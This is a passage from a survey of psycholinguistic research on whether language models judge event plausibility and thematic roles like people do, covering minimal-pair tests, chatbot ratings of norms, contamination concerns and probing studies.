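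Across seven models that read from left to right, accuracy on the unlikely pairs rose steadily with model size, but the largest, MPT, still did worse than people. One would expect today's much larger models to score higher based on this trend alone.

### Frequency, passives and paraphrases

Word frequency cannot explain which sentence in a swapped pair a model prefers, because both sentences contain the same words, but it strongly affects scores across different sentences. The models gave a sentence and its reversal similar scores, with correlations between .57 and .95. For people, the correlation was −.29 on the impossible pairs, because reversing a sensible event usually makes it absurd, and it was not reliably different from zero on the unlikely pairs.

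The models' scores for single sentences depend more on the words than on the event. Their average correlation with people's ratings was .59 for sentences in the impossible pairs and .17 for those in the unlikely pairs. Estimating each influence separately, Kauf and colleagues found that changing an unlikely event into a likely one shifted people's ratings about five times as much as it shifted the models' scores. Sentence length affected every model and word frequency affected most, but neither affected people's ratings.

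Changing sentences from active to passive voice disrupted the models' scores much less. Scores for the active and passive versions of the same sentence correlated at .79 to .93 for the models and .96 for people. The models also did about as well on the passive pairs as on the active ones, so they were not simply treating the first noun as the agent.

The models did worse with paraphrases. "The instructor purchased the computer" means nearly the same as "The teacher bought the laptop", and people's ratings of such sentences correlated at .90. The models' correlations ranged from .27 for BERT to .56 for MPT and RoBERTa. Some of this gap is expected because "instructor" and "teacher" differ in frequency. The correlations compare scores for whole sentences, so they do not show how often a model that ranked "The teacher bought the laptop" above "The laptop bought the teacher" would get the paraphrased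 pair wrong.

### Reading off probabilities or asking

Companies increasingly train language models to follow instructions after training them to predict words. In 2024, Kauf tested whether instruction training changes sentence probabilities, and whether asking an instruction-trained model about plausibility works better than using its probabilities. The models were Mistral, Falcon and MPT, all from 2023 and with 7 billion parameters, each tested with and without instruction training.

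With log probabilities, all six versions got 93% to 97% of the impossible pairs right, 91% to 93% of the DTFit pairs and 71% to 82% of the unlikely pairs. The extra training made little difference overall. Its largest effect was to lower Mistral's score on the unlikely pairs from 82% to 73%.

The answers to questions varied far more. Falcon and MPT did no better than guessing on any of the four questions. Mistral's results on the unlikely pairs depended on the wording:

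| Method | Mistral, word prediction only | Mistral, trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 82% | 73% |
| "Which sentence is more plausible?" | 63% | 84% |
| Yes or no, after a definition of plausibility | 50% | 50% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% |
| Yes or no, without a definition | 14% | 46% |

Guessing would score 25% in the last row, because the model had to answer correctly for both sentences, and 50% in the others. Mistral did better when asked the best question than when judged by its log probabilities, so asking can work, but only with the right wording.

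Log probabilities also changed sensibly with context in most cases. For example, "She had a little beak" is strange after a sentence about a girl being cute, but reasonable after one about her dressing up as a canary.

### A parking ticket from the brake

In all these pairs, the better sentence describes a typical event. A model that simply gave typical events high probabilities would pass, whether the alternative was impossible or only odd. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, therefore compared impossible events with possible events that are also odd. They also controlled whether the last word was related to the rest of the sentence. One of their English items begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the":

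| Last word | Possible | Typical | Related to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

The impossible sentences all give an inanimate thing a role that needs a living being. The researchers took 154 sets of English sentences and 57 sets of Mandarin ones from earlier experiments on readers. They compared sentence probabilities in models trained only to predict words, from families that include Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and BLOOM. (The text of the paper gives 35 models, but its list of scores has 40.) These are five of them, with the percentage of English pairs in which the possible sentence had the higher probability:

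| Model | doctor or stamp | doctor or medication | patient or medication | guest or stamp | guest or medication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 1.7B (2022) | 99.4 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 79.4 | 42.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 100 | 93.5 | 72.9 | 74.8 | 16.8 |
| Mistral NeMo (2024) | 100 | 95.5 | 75.5 | 78.7 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 100 | 98.1 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B (2024) | 100 | 97.4 | 79.4 | 77.4 | 38.7 |

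The last column compares an odd but possible event containing an unrelated word with an impossible event containing a related one. In English, every model scored below chance, with Gemma 2 9B lowest and BLOOM 1.7B highest. In Mandarin, scores ranged from 22.4% for BLOOM 1.7B to exactly 50% for Yi-1.5 6B, a 2024 model.

In one such failure, "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" can get a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "explorer". Texts about cars often mention brakes and rarely mention explorers, which favours "brake" even though the grammar calls for someone who can give a ticket.

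Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word is 16 times as probable at this point if it is related to cars and 4 times as probable if it refers to a person. "Brake" is then 4 times as probable as "explorer", even though the model's probabilities reflect that people, not brakes, give tickets.

The other columns support this reading. When both words are related to the context, or neither is, relatedness can't explain the models' choice, and they still prefer the possible event in roughly 70% to 85% of pairs. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that models may rely on typicality and relatedness rather than knowledge of the world. The results on these matched pairs are also consistent with models having some knowledge of who can do what, which a strong enough association can outweigh.

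Word frequency also affects results on these pairs, because their last words differ. The researchers estimated the effects of relatedness, typicality and frequency together and found that each had a separate effect. Models did better when the possible sentence ended in a common word and worse when the impossible sentence did.

Word relatedness also affects people's first reactions. In the story about the football player, the impossible "helmet" produced a smaller N400 than the unrelated "license". But when people have time to rate the English sentences in this test, they find the impossible ones less plausible than the possible ones.

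Larger models were not better at the hardest comparison, "guest" or "medication". Michaelov and colleagues tested the Pythia models, a 2023 series with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points during training. Accuracy on the other comparisons generally rose with training, and the larger models ended up highest, but the 12-billion-parameter model finished at 29.0% on the hardest one. The Gemma 2 models also did much worse than the first Gemma models, which scored about 40%.

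So the steady improvement with model size that Kauf and colleagues saw on the unlikely pairs does not extend to every kind of unlikely event. The largest model in these English tests has 14 billion parameters, so they don't show what happens in models many times that size.

### Baking a cake inside a sigh

A laptop buying a teacher and a cake baking in a freezer are impossible in different ways. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguished events that break the laws of nature from events that nobody can even picture, which they call inconceivable. They wrote 70 phrases with four endings each. In one experiment, 149 people sorted the events into four categories, with the inconceivable ones labeled "nonsense". In another, 50 people rated how likely each event was, from 0 to 100.

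| Category | "baking a cake inside" | "chilling a drink using" | People who chose this category | Average likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | an oven | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | an airfryer | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | a freezer | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | a sigh | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

People mostly confused neighbouring categories, calling 36% of the improbable events probable, for example, and 24% of the impossible ones nonsense. They could usually tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, but rated both about equally likely. Their categories therefore cannot come from cut-off points on a scale of likelihood, at least not one that people can report as a number.

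Hu and colleagues then measured the average surprisal of each ending in three sizes of GPT-2 (2019) and two of Llama 3 (2024), the larger with 70 billion parameters. In all five, surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable. Word frequency cannot explain the last step, because common words like "yesterday" should make the inconceivable endings less surprising.

The researchers also tested a program that predicts words by counting exact sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It could not separate the four categories. Hu and colleagues conclude that the neural models do more than track which words occur together. The result supports a somewhat narrower claim, that the models do more than count exact sequences. Few texts describe chilling a drink with either snow or fire, so a counting program has little data on either event. A method based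 on similar words, like the word vectors of the 2010s, might have done better.

OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, learned to distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones earlier in training than it learned to distinguish improbable events from impossible ones. This order fits the idea that broad restrictions on words are easier to learn from text than facts about particular objects.

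The models' probabilities matched people's ratings less well at the bottom of the scale, where surprisal varied widely among the impossible and inconceivable endings but people rated nearly all of them close to zero. Hu and colleagues think it most likely that people treat inconceivable events as different in kind, much as a calculator would reject the square root of a dog, and that the statistics of language happen to be enough to separate the same cases.

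### Do the results conflict?

Researchers report similar results for impossible events but disagree about whether these results reflect knowledge of what is possible. Kauf and colleagues found that models almost always choose a typical event over an impossible one. In the test by Michaelov and colleagues, "doctor" also scored higher than "medication" in 86% to 98% of the English pairs. Typical events are both possible and related to their context, so these pairs cannot settle the question.

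Hu and colleagues found that models correctly rank odd events above impossible ones, and Michaelov and colleagues did not, but the difference may come from how related the words were to their contexts. In the published examples from Hu and colleagues, the word that makes the event possible is at least as related to the context as the word that makes it impossible. Snow has at least as much to do with chilling a drink as fire has, and detergent has more to do with washing hair than a rainbow has. When Michaelov and colleagues matched the words for relatedness, the models also usually chose the possible event.

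A test combining the two designs might compare "baking a cake inside a helmet", which is odd but possible with a metal helmet, with "baking a cake inside a recipe", which makes no sense but uses words related to baking.

Kauf and colleagues also use "impossible" differently from Hu and colleagues. A laptop buying a teacher violates the verb's requirement for a living agent, which Hu and colleagues mention as another way for an event to be inconceivable. The impossible events in Kauf and colleagues' easiest pairs are therefore closer to what Hu and colleagues call inconceivable, such as baking a cake in a sigh, than to what they call impossible, such as baking one in a freezer.

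The findings conflict more substantially over likely and unlikely events that are both possible. Models from 2018 to 2023 often failed to prefer the nanny tutoring the boy over the boy tutoring the nanny, but all five models that Hu and colleagues tested separated the probable endings from the improbable ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that social events are harder than physical ones, because it is easy to imagine a context in which a boy tutors a nanny or an actor wins a battle. The items also differ in predictability, since most people could guess "an oven" after "baking a cake inside" but few would guess "the boy" after "The nanny tutored".

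The measures also differ. *Shades of Zero* mainly reports averages over the items in each category, and these averages can differ clearly even when a model gets some individual pairs wrong.

### Choosing between two readings in Turkish

In all of these tests, a model compares sentences that describe different events, but plausibility can also help a reader interpret a single ambiguous sentence, as it did with "The crook arrested by the detective". Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, tested this with Turkish sentences that mean something like "The bodyguard of the fashion model who ran away from reporters was very strong". Either person could have run away, but people who know about fashion models and reporters will think first of the fashion model.

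In Turkish, the clause about running away comes before both nouns, so readers and models face the same choice between them. Karakaş wrote 40 such sentences, all of which allow both readings. In half of them, plausibility favours the person named first in the English version, such as the bodyguard, and in the other half the person named second, such as the fashion model.

The researcher asked 86 native speakers to say who had done the action. To test three language models, the researcher compared the log probabilities of two short continuations, each fitting only one reading. The table shows how often people and models chose the first person.

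| | Plausibility favours the first person | Plausibility favours the second person | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.2% | 26.3% | +38.9 |
| Turkish GPT-2 (2024) | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B, adapted to Turkish (2025) | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| Qwen3 30B (July 2025) | 70% | 90% | −20 |

People's choices followed plausibility closely. Across sentences, their choices correlated with the strength of the bias in separate ratings (ρ = .85). None of the models shifted reliably in the right direction.

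The paper's subtitle, "Humans Succeed, Large Language Models Do not", is too broad for this evidence. The first two models are small, and Karakaş tested Qwen3 on only 20 sentences, so its 20-point shift in the wrong direction is a difference of two sentences. The size of Qwen3's preference, measured in log probability, also moved the wrong way by a statistically reliable amount. But the average difference was about 5.7 natural-log units per token, a factor of about 300, and a gap that large may reflect the wording of the continuations as much as the plausibility of the events. Karakaş also notes that instruction tuning can make a model's probabilities too extreme.

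The tasks also differed, because people answered a direct question about who had run away, while the models only scored the two continuations. Karakaş left out the strongest models that can handle Turkish. Qwen3 is the newest model in any of these studies, so their results do not cover the leading models of late 2026.

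## Asking chatbots for ratings, 2024 to 2026

The thematic fit norms are people's answers to questions, so the most direct way to compare a chatbot with them is to ask it questions too. Asking can understate what a model has learned, as the tests of sentence plausibility showed, but it works even when a company doesn't release its model's probabilities. Alshemali and colleagues were the first to ask chatbots for thematic fit scores. They posted their study in October 2024 and later revised it, and the two versions report noticeably different scores.

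### Eight ways to ask

The researchers varied the task in three respects, with two options for each, which gives eight conditions:

- The model either answers one direct question or reasons in steps first.
- It receives either a bare triple of verb, noun and role, or sentences that it has written around the triple.
- It gives either a number or one of five labels.

The longest route has five steps. With invented answers, "eat", "pizza" and the patient role might go through it like this:

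1. The model writes five sentences in which pizza is the patient of "eat", such as "We ate pizza after the match."
2. It checks whether each sentence makes sense and uses pizza in the right role.
3. It lists the relevant properties of pizza: a food, solid, easy to chew.
4. It lists the properties that the patient of "eat" should have: edible, small enough to bite.
5. It compares the two lists and rates the fit, here with a number close to 1 or the top label.

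The final score is the average over the five sentences. The bare-triple conditions skip writing and checking sentences, and the direct-question conditions skip the lists of properties. If the model fails to produce usable sentences, the program uses the bare triple instead.

The two lists amount to the 1997 theory of roles as concepts, rewritten as instructions.

### GPT-4 Turbo against the earlier systems

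The first version of the study tested GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from January 2024, in all eight conditions. These are its rank correlations with the human ratings:

| Reasoning | Input | Output | Locations | Instruments | Padó | McRae |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct | triple | number | .62 | .73 | .56 | .50 |
| direct | triple | label | .62 | .74 | .54 | .48 |
| direct | sentences | number | .43 | .63 | .52 | .48 |
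| direct | sentences | label | .52 | .68 | .54 | .51 |
| steps | triple | number | .77 | .67 | .28 | .33 |
| steps | triple | label | .77 | .68 | .28 | .36 |
| steps | sentences | number | .53 | .66 | .54 | .42 |
| steps | sentences | label | .57 | .68 | .53 | .45 |
| Best earlier systems | | | .46 | .48 | .59 | .44 |

GPT-4 Turbo beat the earlier systems on three of the four datasets even in the simplest condition, a direct question about a bare triple. Tilk and Hong had trained their networks on role-labelled events for this purpose, but GPT-4 Turbo had no such training.

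Reasoning in steps raised the score on locations from .62 to .77 but halved it on Padó's norms, from .56 to .28. Alshemali and colleagues found that steps work best where the role's name makes its meaning clear, as "location" does. Padó's and McRae's sets instead use the linguistic labels Arg0, roughly the agent, and Arg1, roughly the patient. A model that misreads the label will list the wrong requirements and then reason from them. When the model was also given sentences, which show who is doing what, the score with steps on Padó's norms recovered to about .54.

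Elsewhere, the sentences mostly made the results worse. With a direct question and a numeric answer, they lowered the score on locations from .62 to .43. The models often wrote sentences that made no sense or put the noun in the wrong role, and they could not reliably filter these out. For example, people rated pizza as the agent of "eat" 1.3 out of 7. The easiest sentence to write with those two words has a person eating the pizza, and a model that rates that sentence will give a high rating to an item that belongs near the bottom. These errors mainly affect poor fits, since a good fit is easy to put into a sensible sentence. They therefore raise the ratings of poor fits toward those of good fits and blur the ranking.

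The labels helped GPT-4 Turbo mainly in the conditions with sentences, and made almost no difference for direct questions about a triple. They lowered the scores of Meta's CodeLlama 70B, the other model in the first version.

In the revised study, GPT-4 Turbo's best scores are .69 on locations, .70 on instruments, .59 on Padó's norms and .66 on McRae's. The comparison includes the same earlier systems and leaves out the feature overlap method, which had reached .50 on instruments. GPT-4 Turbo is far ahead of the listed systems on three sets and level on Padó's, where the earlier system's .59 comes from the best of several training runs.

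Between the two versions, the best score on McRae's norms rose from .51 to .66, and the best on locations fell from .77 to .69. The rise on McRae's norms is nearly twice the entire gain from Greenberg's word vectors to the best neural network, which was .08. The researchers changed at least the labels, whose extremes went from "Near-Impossible" and "Near-Perfect" to "Unlikely/Impossible" and "Perfect". It is unclear how much of the shift this caused, but the model cannot have learned more about events between the two versions.

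The revision adds two small open models and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. GPT-4.1 did worse than GPT-4 Turbo. The drop seems unlikely to reflect weaker knowledge of who arrests whom or where people eat. A correlation with these norms also depends on how a model interprets the role labels and how finely it uses the scale, and either can change from one release to the next. The settings may also have mattered, since the researchers chose them by testing GPT-3.5 on 20 of the instrument items. Companies have since released much stronger models than these two, so neither set of scores shows the best a chatbot can do on the norms.

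### How high a score can go

A model cannot be expected to agree with human raters much better than they agree with each other. Alshemali and colleagues estimate that this limits the correlations to somewhere between the mid .60s and the mid .70s, close to the earlier estimates of .7 between two people and .75 between two groups. By this standard, GPT-4 Turbo has reached the human range on three of the four sets but falls short on Padó's.

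That range is a fair description of how well people agree, but it is probably too low as a ceiling. Suppose that each group's average rating is a judgement that everyone shares plus some random noise, and that the noise in the two groups is independent and equally large. If the two groups correlate at r, a model that captured the shared judgement exactly would correlate with either group at

√r

because the model adds no noise of its own. For r = .75 this is about .87. A score of .70 can then match the agreement between two groups of people and still leave room for improvement, and the .77 on locations in the first version is not a sign that something went wrong.

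The sets are also small. A rough 95% interval around a score of .69 on the 274 locations runs from about .62 to .75, and one around .59 on Padó's 414 items runs from about .52 to .65. The true intervals are wider, because items that share a verb are not independent. GPT-4 Turbo's lead over the earlier systems on locations is much too large to be sampling error, but the gap between .73 and .74 on instruments is well within it. Reporting the best of eight conditions also biases the scores upward, because the researchers picked the best one using the same ratings that they report.

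### What the raters were asked

Alshemali and colleagues tried giving the model full sentences to bring its test closer to the human one. They argue that the original raters saw full sentences and that later researchers overlooked this.

The 1998 paper does not support this. McRae and colleagues asked their raters only how common it is for, say, a crook "to arrest someone". The 120 students who saw sentence fragments wrote endings and gave no ratings. The wording of the rating question made clear which role was meant and that the other participant was a person, so the raters had more context than a bare triple gives. They had much less than a sentence like "We ate pizza after the match" gives, since it supplies companions and an occasion.

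All eight conditions differ from the human task in two other ways. The raters judged how common an event was, whereas the models are asked how well a noun fits. The raters also saw five nouns at once, so seeing "cop" could lower their rating of "crook", but the model rates one triple at a time.

It is unclear whether a researcher should copy the column of nouns when asking a model for ratings. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide to collecting ratings from models, recommends a fresh query for every item, because a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. To check for this influence, the guide suggests submitting the same list in two different orders. If the two sets of ratings correlate below .96, the answers probably depend on the order. Separate queries produce stable ratings, but people's ratings may also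 depend on the neighbouring items, and separate queries are meant to prevent that kind of influence.

Chatbots do not automatically agree with people on other kinds of rating. Conde and colleagues got a rank correlation of .8 with human ratings of how familiar English words are, without any special training. But *To Words and Beyond* (2026) found that, without special training, models' predictions of how memorable words and sentences are did not correlate with the human data. GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the norms therefore reflect something the model has learned about verbs and nouns, or about the norms.

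### Could the models have seen the ratings?

The norms date from the 1990s and 2000s, and anyone can download them. A chatbot trained on a large part of the web may have had the lists, or articles that quote them, in its training data. If so, it would be repeating what students wrote on a questionnaire, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it could rate a new noun.

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could accurately recall items, had learned how the scoring worked, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. This shows that models do pick up published questionnaires, but those questionnaires are far better known than a list of 1,444 verbs and nouns with ratings, so the same contamination may or may not have happened with the list.

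A model might also benefit from ratings in its training data without remembering any single one. In *To Words and Beyond*, a few hundred training examples were generally enough to bring a model's predictions into line with human data, even for memorability, which it could not predict beforehand. That training focused on one task, and a list of ratings somewhere among trillions of words would have a much weaker effect. But McRae's norms alone contain more than a few hundred examples.

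Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-4 Turbo's training text included the human ratings it is tested against. Conde and colleagues call such contamination a chief concern with commercial models and with models released without their training text, and they think it can make the models' abilities impossible to evaluate. They recommend fully open models, such as OLMo and Pythia, wherever these agree with people well enough. In their experience commercial models still give much better ratings, so researchers often have to choose between the best ratings and ratings whose origin can be traced.

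GPT-4 Turbo is not reproducing memorized ratings. If it were, it would score close to 1, and asking it to list the properties of a crook before answering would be unlikely to halve its score. Padó's norms are about as easy to find as the others, yet on them it only matched the best earlier network, which had not been trained on any ratings. Partial exposure to the ratings during training is harder to rule out. The cleanest test is to compare a model with ratings that people gave after the model was finished.

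### New events and new ratings

In 2026, Baghel and colleagues collected such ratings for another purpose, creating sentences for research on event knowledge. Psychologists in this field need sentences that differ in only one participant, and writing them by hand takes a long time. Their system, STRIVE, uses one model to write the sentences and another to check them. Each set has four sentences that differ only in the agent, which changes in steps from clearly plausible to clearly implausible. In one set, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player and a ballerina each catch a soccer ball.

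Six models wrote sets for 60 verbs. A set counted as high quality only if the judge agreed with the intended category of all four agents, approved of the scene, and found the agents easy to tell apart in a photograph, because psychologists also use such sets with pictures.

With a basic prompt, GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, produced high-quality sets for 16.7% of the verbs. This rose to 28.3% when the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing the agents, and to 75.0% when it could also revise each set up to three times in response to the judge's criticism.

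The photograph check is part of the reason these starting figures are low. Counting only whether all four agents were in the right categories, GPT-5.1 went from 51.7% without revision to 86.7% with it, using written reasoning both times. People agreed poorly about which professions look alike, so the plausibility figures are more trustworthy, and they are also the ones relevant to event knowledge.

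A larger problem is that GPT-5.1 was also the judge, and its own criticism had guided the revisions. A second judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, passed 51.7% of GPT-5.1's unrevised sets but only 41.7% of the revised ones. For sets by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, revision raised the pass rate from 28.3% to 74.5% with GPT-5.1 as judge, but only from 51.7% to 56.4% with Qwen. The four open models did make large gains with Qwen as judge, but Qwen had also supplied the criticism for those revisions. Revision clearly helps a model satisfy the judge that supplies the criticism, but there is little evidence that the sets improve by any other standard.

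### Where people and models disagree

The human study is stronger evidence because it checks the judges against people. Eight undergraduate researchers in psycholinguistics, all volunteers, rated 30 sets, or 120 sentences. Baghel and colleagues included both good and bad sets. Each person rated every sentence from 1 (clearly plausible) to 4 (clearly implausible), which gave 960 ratings. The table compares these ratings with the answers of the best judge, GPT-5.1 set to high reasoning.

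| Intended category | Average human rating | How often people called it plausible | Correct answers by the best judge, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| clearly plausible | 1.21 | 93% | 28 |
| somewhat plausible | 1.89 | 75% | 9 |
| somewhat implausible | 2.58 | 43% | 17 |
| clearly implausible | 3.86 | 4% | 28 |

The averages rise in the intended order, and each step is statistically reliable. People varied most on the somewhat implausible sentences, which they called plausible almost half the time. The best judge got 57% of these right, the figure Baghel and colleagues stress. It did even worse on the somewhat plausible sentences, naming the exact category for 9 of 30, but confusing "somewhat" with "clearly" plausible is a smaller mistake than calling a plausible event implausible.

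One of Claude Sonnet 4.6's sets shows why the middle of the plausibility scale is difficult. The event is digging a trench with a shovel at a construction site, and the agents are a construction worker, a plumber, an archaeologist and a surgeon. The archaeologist is meant to be somewhat implausible, but archaeologists do dig trenches with shovels, in many countries on building sites before construction starts. Someone who knows this will correctly call the sentence plausible.

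Combining judges did not help. A majority vote among the six better configurations of the judge models got 48% right, less than the best configuration alone. All 11 configurations failed on the same 5 of the 30 somewhat implausible sentences. The models tend to make the same mistakes, or the intended answers are sometimes debatable.

Overall, GPT-5.1 agreed with the raters as well as they agreed with each other. On the four categories, Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) averaged .529 between two people and .530 between GPT-5.1 and a person. Nobody had rated these sentences before, so the model cannot have memorized the answers. This makes it less likely that contamination explains most of the agreement on the older norms, though the two tasks differ. STRIVE's judges rate whole events, and their prompt explains at length how the categories differ.

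The comparison also shows how quickly results from older models become outdated. Baghel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Samuel Amouyal and colleagues, who found that even GPT-4 did not make fine enough distinctions to replace people in checking experimental sentences. Two years later, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 met a preset standard for replacing a human rater on the four categories. The other judges did not, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which is smaller than GPT-5.1 but has a higher version number.

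Letting a model reason before judging nearly always helped here, whereas it had hurt GPT-4 Turbo on Padó's norms. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 went from 72 correct answers out of 120 to 82. Asking a model for its judgment also worked better than comparing the probabilities it assigned, the reverse of what Hu and Levy found with older models. Baghel and colleagues ranked the four agents by the probability that Qwen3-30B gave to each after a description of the scene, and got 48% right. When asked to judge, the same model got 64% right without reasoning and 67% with it, but it also had the benefit of the long prompt, so the comparison was not quite even.

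"Eat" was one of the hardest verbs for the system, which produced a high-quality set in only 3 of 61 attempts, compared with 25 of 59 for "throw". Almost everybody eats and no occupation is known for it, so there is no typical eater to put at the top of the scale and hardly anyone to put at the bottom. The difficulty is specific to the agent role, because largely different verbs succeeded when the researchers varied the patient instead. In one comparison across five models, only 3% of model-verb pairs gave a high-quality set for both roles.

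## Whether models represent who did what to whom, 2020 to 2026

On previously unrated sentences, GPT-5.1 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. A model could do this by tracking who does what in an event, or by some simpler method. Since 2020, researchers have argued about whether a system that learns only from text can know what words mean. They have also searched models' internal activity for signs that the models represent who does what.

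### Can text alone teach meaning?

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the link between an expression and what its speaker intends to communicate, and text contains only the expressions. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable, and an octopus taps the cable. As Guerzhoy (2024) retells it in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, the octopus learns the patterns so well that its replies fool the people, but harder questions expose it. In one such question from the original paper, an islander facing an angry bear asks how to defend herself with some sticks.

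Bender and Koller's islander is in effect asking how well a stick fits the instrument role in fending off a bear. On their view, a model can match people's ratings for pizza and forks because people often write about meals, but it should fail on events that text rarely covers. Models' trouble with paintballs and nannies fits this prediction. The bear example no longer does, since a current chatbot answers the question easily, though the web also has plenty of advice about bears. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out a more basic problem, that Bender and Koller's conclusion follows from their definition of meaning. If meaning requires access to intentions, no score on any set of norms could count against the argument.

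Critics have mostly attacked the definition. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that "understanding" covers several abilities, and that text is enough for structural knowledge of a language but acting in the world also takes motor skills. In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that much of meaning lies in how concepts relate to one another. On their view, a model that relates "arrest" to police, suspects and custody in the right ways already has a good part of the word's meaning. Thematic fit is a relation of this kind, so they would expect models to learn it from text and to have internal relations that resemble those in people's heads.

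*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers some evidence that text preserves many of the relations found in images. Representations learned from text alone and from images alone can line up closely after a simple linear transformation. This doesn't answer Bender and Koller, who asked for a link to what speakers intend. It also settles little about events, because a model can know that a cop resembles a guard without knowing which of two people made the arrest.

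In 2024, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues instead distinguished command of a language from the use of language to think about the world, two abilities that the human brain handles with different systems. A model could then be excellent at the first and poor at the second. Thematic fit draws on both, since grammar shows that the cop did the arresting, while knowledge of the world is needed to recognize that cops usually do. This position predicts uneven results, with models assigning roles correctly in a sentence but misjudging how plausible the event is.

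In 2021, Ivanova and colleagues asked people to judge whether events shown in pictures or described in sentences were plausible. The brain's language network responded to the pictures too, though less than to the sentences. But two people who had lost most of their language through brain damage could still judge the pictures. The network therefore takes part in judging pictured events but is not necessary for it. Because these two people had used language for decades before the damage, the result shows that event knowledge can survive the loss of most language, but not that people acquire it without language.

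### Comparing whole sentences

Denning and colleagues cite another finding from the same 2021 study, that working out roles in a sentence engages the language network. They conclude that roles are a fairer test of a language model than logic or common sense. They studied four models that had learned only by predicting words: BERT, the smallest GPT-2, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Persimmon with 8 billion.

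In the first experiment they wrote 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and made four variants of each.

| Variant | Nouns and verb | Grammar | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer | near-synonyms | active | same |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | passive | same |
| The author saved the lawyer | same | active | swapped |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | near-synonyms | passive | swapped |

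A language model turns each word into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. Denning and colleagues took the list at a point where it can reflect the whole sentence, which is the full stop for models that read from left to right. They used cosine similarity to measure whether the original sentence was closer to its passive version or to a version with the roles swapped.

In all four models, the version with swapped roles was the most similar to the original sentence. This held in at least 95% of the sets for BERT and in 77% to 91% for Llama 2. People who rated the same pairs from 1 to 100 judged similarity by the roles. They rated the passive version as similar to the original as the version with near-synonyms, and the swapped version no more similar than the one that changed everything.

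Shared words probably explain some of the models' preference. "The author saved the lawyer" contains exactly the words of the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by". In the models, the near-synonym version, which keeps both the grammar and the roles, was further from the original than either sentence that reuses its nouns and verb. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people were asked about similarity, whereas a model's activity at the full stop serves to predict the next word, which often depends more on topic and style than on who saved whom.

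### Hidden units and attention heads

Roles might still be present in a small part of the activity and be hidden by the rest. To look for them, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 grammatical structures, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They then trained a simple program, a linear classifier, to decide, from the activity for two sentences, whether the same person does the giving in both. It learned from ten structures, and they tested it on the other two, in all 66 possible combinations, so it could not succeed by memorizing one structure.

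Most layers of most models were less than 60% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged about 63%, but ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures the researchers held out. For comparison, about 70% of people rated the pair with matching roles as more similar.

Attention heads gave a clearer result. These parts of the network pass information between words, and each head assigns every pair of words a weight that sets how much passes from one to the other. The classifier was 79% accurate using the weights of one of BERT's 144 heads, in the second-to-last layer, and its accuracy barely changed when the two sentences differed more in grammar. In this head, the verb gave more weight to the agent than to the patient in most structures, whichever was the subject. Denning and colleagues could run this test only on BERT, because in the other models a word cannot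 draw on later words.

They conclude that role information is available to the models but only weakly influences their representations. The weights of one attention head are enough to tell giver from recipient, but the activity that represents the whole sentence hardly changes when the roles do. They leave for later work the question of whether BERT's predictions depend on that head. Ettinger's waitress and customer sentences show that BERT's predictions do shift somewhat when the roles change.

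### Reading information out and taking it away

Researchers train a classifier, called a probe, on a network's internal activity to recover some fact about the input, such as which noun is the agent. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activity contains that fact in a form that a simple program can extract.

A probe may be able to identify the agent from a network's activity even if no later layer uses that information, because the trace of the agent may be a by-product of some other computation. A probe that is flexible enough can also learn part of the task itself from its training examples.

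An ablation tests whether a model uses part of its internal activity. The researcher erases that activity, or switches off some components, and checks whether the model's answers change. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), models had to keep track of which objects were in which boxes. The researchers trained probes to detect that an object had been taken out of a box, using the activity at the word for the object and at the word for the box. Erasing the signal at the object's word changed the models' answers, but erasing it at the box's word did not, so the models used only the signal at the object's word.

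Ablation results can also be misleading. Erasing almost any part of a network damages it to some degree, so researchers have to show that erasing a random part of the same size does less damage. And if a network stores the same information in several places, removing one copy may change nothing, even though the network normally uses that copy.

### Models of different sizes

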